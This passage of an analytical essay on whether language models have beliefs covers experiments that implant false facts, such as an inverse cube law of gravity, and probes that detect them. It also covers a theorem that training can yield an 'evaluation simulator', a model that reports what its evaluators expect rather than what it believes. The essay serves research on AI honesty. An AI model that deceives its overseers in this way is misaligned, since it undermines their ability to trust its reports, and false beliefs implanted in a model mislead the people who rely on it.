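The experiments tested 24 false facts, mostly on a version of Llama with 70 billion parameters. Some were plausible recent events, such as a golfer turning down a move to another tour. Others were subtle technical errors, such as the claim that Roman concrete repairs itself by absorbing methane. The most absurd contradicted basic knowledge, such as the claim that gravity follows an inverse cube law.

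To see whether a model applied the fact about cakes, the researchers asked it to write code for a smart oven, describe safety rules for a commercial bakery and estimate what a bakery spends on maintaining its equipment. They then challenged the model by telling it, in one test, that it had just been trained on something false and should answer from first principles. In another test, a second model argued with it over four turns of conversation.

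The researchers trained their standard probe to tell true from false answers to 200 general knowledge questions. An implanted fact passed if the probe classified the false answer as true and the true answer as false. The adversarial probe was a stricter test, meant to find any direction that separated implanted falsehoods from truths. The researchers used a smaller model for this test, with 20 false facts and 20 true ones implanted, and included 20 facts they had not implanted. They trained the probe on 59 of these 60 topics and tested it on the remaining one. Direct editing of the weights did badly throughout, but the other two methods gave more interesting results.

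| Implanted fact | In ordinary tasks | When challenged | Standard probe | Adversarial probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| From instructions | Model usually applies it | Model often gives it up | Usually reads it as true | Detects it as false |
| From documents, plausible event | Model applies it | Model keeps it | Reads it as true | Mostly fails to detect it |
| From documents, subtle error | Model applies it | Model mostly keeps it | Reads it as true | Detects it as false |
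| From documents, absurd claim | Model applies it less reliably | Model sometimes gives it up | Reads it as true less often | Detects it as false |

Behaviour and activations both indicate that the model has something very like a belief about plausible events, and that absurd claims are different. The model trained on the inverse cube law used it to solve physics problems but could call it false when asked to criticise a text that stated it, which looks like an in-between belief.

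The two kinds of test give different results for facts that came from instructions. The standard probe classified these facts as true, although the model often abandoned them under pressure. Perhaps the model accepted them for the length of the conversation without believing them, and the probe cannot distinguish acceptance from belief. Another explanation is possible for the challenge that told the model to answer from first principles and disregard what it had been taught. A model that gave up a fact in response may only have been following the newer instruction.

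For subtle errors, the disagreement goes the other way. The model applies and defends the claim about Roman concrete, yet the adversarial probe can distinguish it from a truth. Slocum and colleagues advise against assuming from this that the model really knows the claim is false. The invented documents contained more words of surprise than ordinary web pages, and the probe may have relied partly on how normal the material seemed. They included implanted truths to rule out such clues, but may not have removed all of them. They also used a smaller model for this probe than for most of the behavioural tests. The model's defence of the claim therefore seems better evidence here than the probe's result.

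### Dispositions in a test for representations

By Herrmann and Levinstein's criterion of use, a state is belief-like only if changing it would change what the model writes. That is a claim about what the model would do under certain conditions, so this test for representations is partly a test of dispositions. Fodor could accept this, since he thought a representation has to play the right role to be a belief. The criterion also requires a particular inner state, which many dispositionalists think a believer could do without, so it doesn't prove them right. The criterion fits best with the combined view, on which dispositions determine what a state is about and the state causes the behaviour.

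Gurnee, Sofroniew, Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic give dispositions an even larger role in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (2026). According to MindBlog's *Do Language Models Have a Global Workspace?* (2026), their tool measures each activation's average effect, across many contexts, on what the model eventually writes, in order to identify the concepts that the activations are "poised to verbalize". They argue that the states it finds resemble the brain's "global workspace", a proposed system that makes a small set of representations available for speech, reasoning and other flexible uses while most processing goes on without them.

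If they are right, one inner state can serve many tasks, much as Evans thought a single belief can serve many projects. But having a concept ready for use is not the same as having a belief. A state that makes a model ready to write "beer" does not determine whether it will write that there is beer in the fridge or that there is none. In *Does Claude possess a conscious global workspace?*, a commentary, Dehaene and Naccache (2026) discuss whether such a workspace is conscious. Schwitzgebel would need an answer before he could say that a model fully believes anything.

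Representationalists and dispositionalists would describe a concealed belief differently. Suppose a model always says that people should bake cakes at 450°F, but a reliable probe classifies "350°F" as true. A representationalist can say that the model believes 350°F and hides it, like the villagers who never show that they think their king is a coward. A dispositionalist will treat the probe's result as evidence about untested dispositions, such as whether the model would set a real oven to 350°F if it controlled one. If it would, both sides can say that the model's answers conceal a belief. If the state that the probe detects could never affect what the model does, it fails the criterion of use, and Herrmann and Levinstein would not call it belief-like either.

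Dispositionalists can also look for a hidden pattern without examining the model's internals. Smolin and Wilder (2026), in *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*, asked models about 500 cases in each of three areas: whether a patient should have a test for kidney disease, whether a player in the game Werewolf was the werewolf, and how a social science experiment had turned out. They put each case to a model in 16 ways, asking for a probability in some and a decision or a bet in others. They then checked whether one number for each case, which they interpreted as the model's degree of belief, could predict the model's answers to questions they had held back.

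For some of the decisions, they used the formula

logit(P) = α + β[logit(z) − logit(t)]

Here P is the probability that the model decides to act, z is its degree of belief, and t is how likely something must be before acting is worthwhile. The numbers α and β describe how the model turns beliefs into choices, and logit(x) is the logarithm of x/(1 − x). If missing a case of kidney disease is twice as bad as an unnecessary test, testing is worthwhile when the probability of disease is above one in three. If α is 0 and β is 3, the model would order the test 89 per cent of the time when z is 0.5 and 11 per cent when z is 0.2.

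For highly capable models, the predictions ranked two cases correctly about 80 to 95 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent for guessing. Weaker models were much less predictable. Herrmann and Levinstein's 2024 view that behaviour is too limited to reveal a model's beliefs therefore looks too pessimistic about today's best models, at least on questions with two possible answers. The result favours interpretationism, because attributing a belief to these models helps to predict what they will do.

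Smolin and Wilder's method has the same weakness as other tests that rely on a model's answers. If a model consistently acted as though a healthy patient were ill, one number could still predict everything it said, but that number might be unrelated to what a probe would find inside the model.

### Training a model to report what it believes

Developers could avoid this difficulty if they could train a model to say honestly what it believes. This problem is called eliciting latent knowledge, where "latent" facts are those the questioners cannot observe directly. Friedl, Ward and colleagues (2026) argue in *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* that one large class of training methods cannot guarantee success.

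They distinguish truthful answers, which match the world, from honest ones, which match the agent's best guess. If o is what the agent observes and P is the agent's own probability, the answer y is honest when

P(y | o) ≥ P(y′ | o) for every alternative y′.

An honest agent can therefore be wrong. But Friedl and colleagues prove that, in suitable environments, if an agent is capable enough and has enough information, its honest answers are exactly the true ones. So rewarding true answers seems a sensible way to train for honesty.

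Developers can reward only what they judge to be true. Suppose they train the grocery agent to say whether there is beer in the fridge. They judge its answers by a photograph of the shelf. The agent sees the same photograph but also knows how much the bottles weigh. In every training case, any bottles in the photograph are full, so the developers are always right. An honest agent gets full marks, but so does one that gives whatever answer it predicts the developers would give, which Friedl and colleagues call an evaluation simulator. If someone later puts empty bottles back in the fridge, the honest agent will say that there is no beer, but the simulator will say that there is, because the developers would think so from the photograph.

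If the training cases had included empty bottles, the developers would have rewarded the wrong answer, and an agent that learned to predict their mistakes would have scored better than an honest one. Friedl and colleagues prove that when evaluators make mistakes that an agent can learn during training, every agent that scores as well as possible on their feedback is a simulator.

The impossibility theorem concerns the more hopeful case in which the developers make no mistakes during training. It relies on these assumptions:

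- The agent and the developers describe the world with the same variables, and each question asks clearly for the value of one of them.
- The agent is never wrong about what it directly observes.
- The developers reward an answer when it matches their own best guess, and their guess can depend only on what they observe.
- Their guesses are always right in training but would be wrong in some situation outside it.
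- The training method is indifferent between agents that do as well as possible in training, so it may produce any of them.

It follows that training *may* produce a simulator instead of an honest agent. Both get full marks, so a method that does not favor either cannot rule out the simulator. The theorem therefore shows that such training cannot guarantee honesty, but not that an honest agent is impossible or even unlikely, so the paper's title is stronger than its result.

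Much depends on the assumption of indifference. Real training methods may favour some successful agents over others, perhaps because some are simpler to learn. It is not obvious which kind they would favour. A simulator has to predict the developers as well as keep track of the beer, which sounds more complicated, but in the fridge example it could ignore the weight of the bottles and look only at the photograph.

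The theorem also does not rule out methods that look inside the agent. Friedl and colleagues suggest that researchers explore using internal states for feedback in training. A probe might show that the agent represents the bottles as empty while it says that there is beer. But researchers would have to train the probe on cases they could check, and in those cases what is true may match what the developers would say, so the probe might learn to read the agent's representation of what the developers would say instead. Changing the activations could show that the agent uses the state the probe reads, but researchers would need a case in which the two differ to tell which one the state represents.
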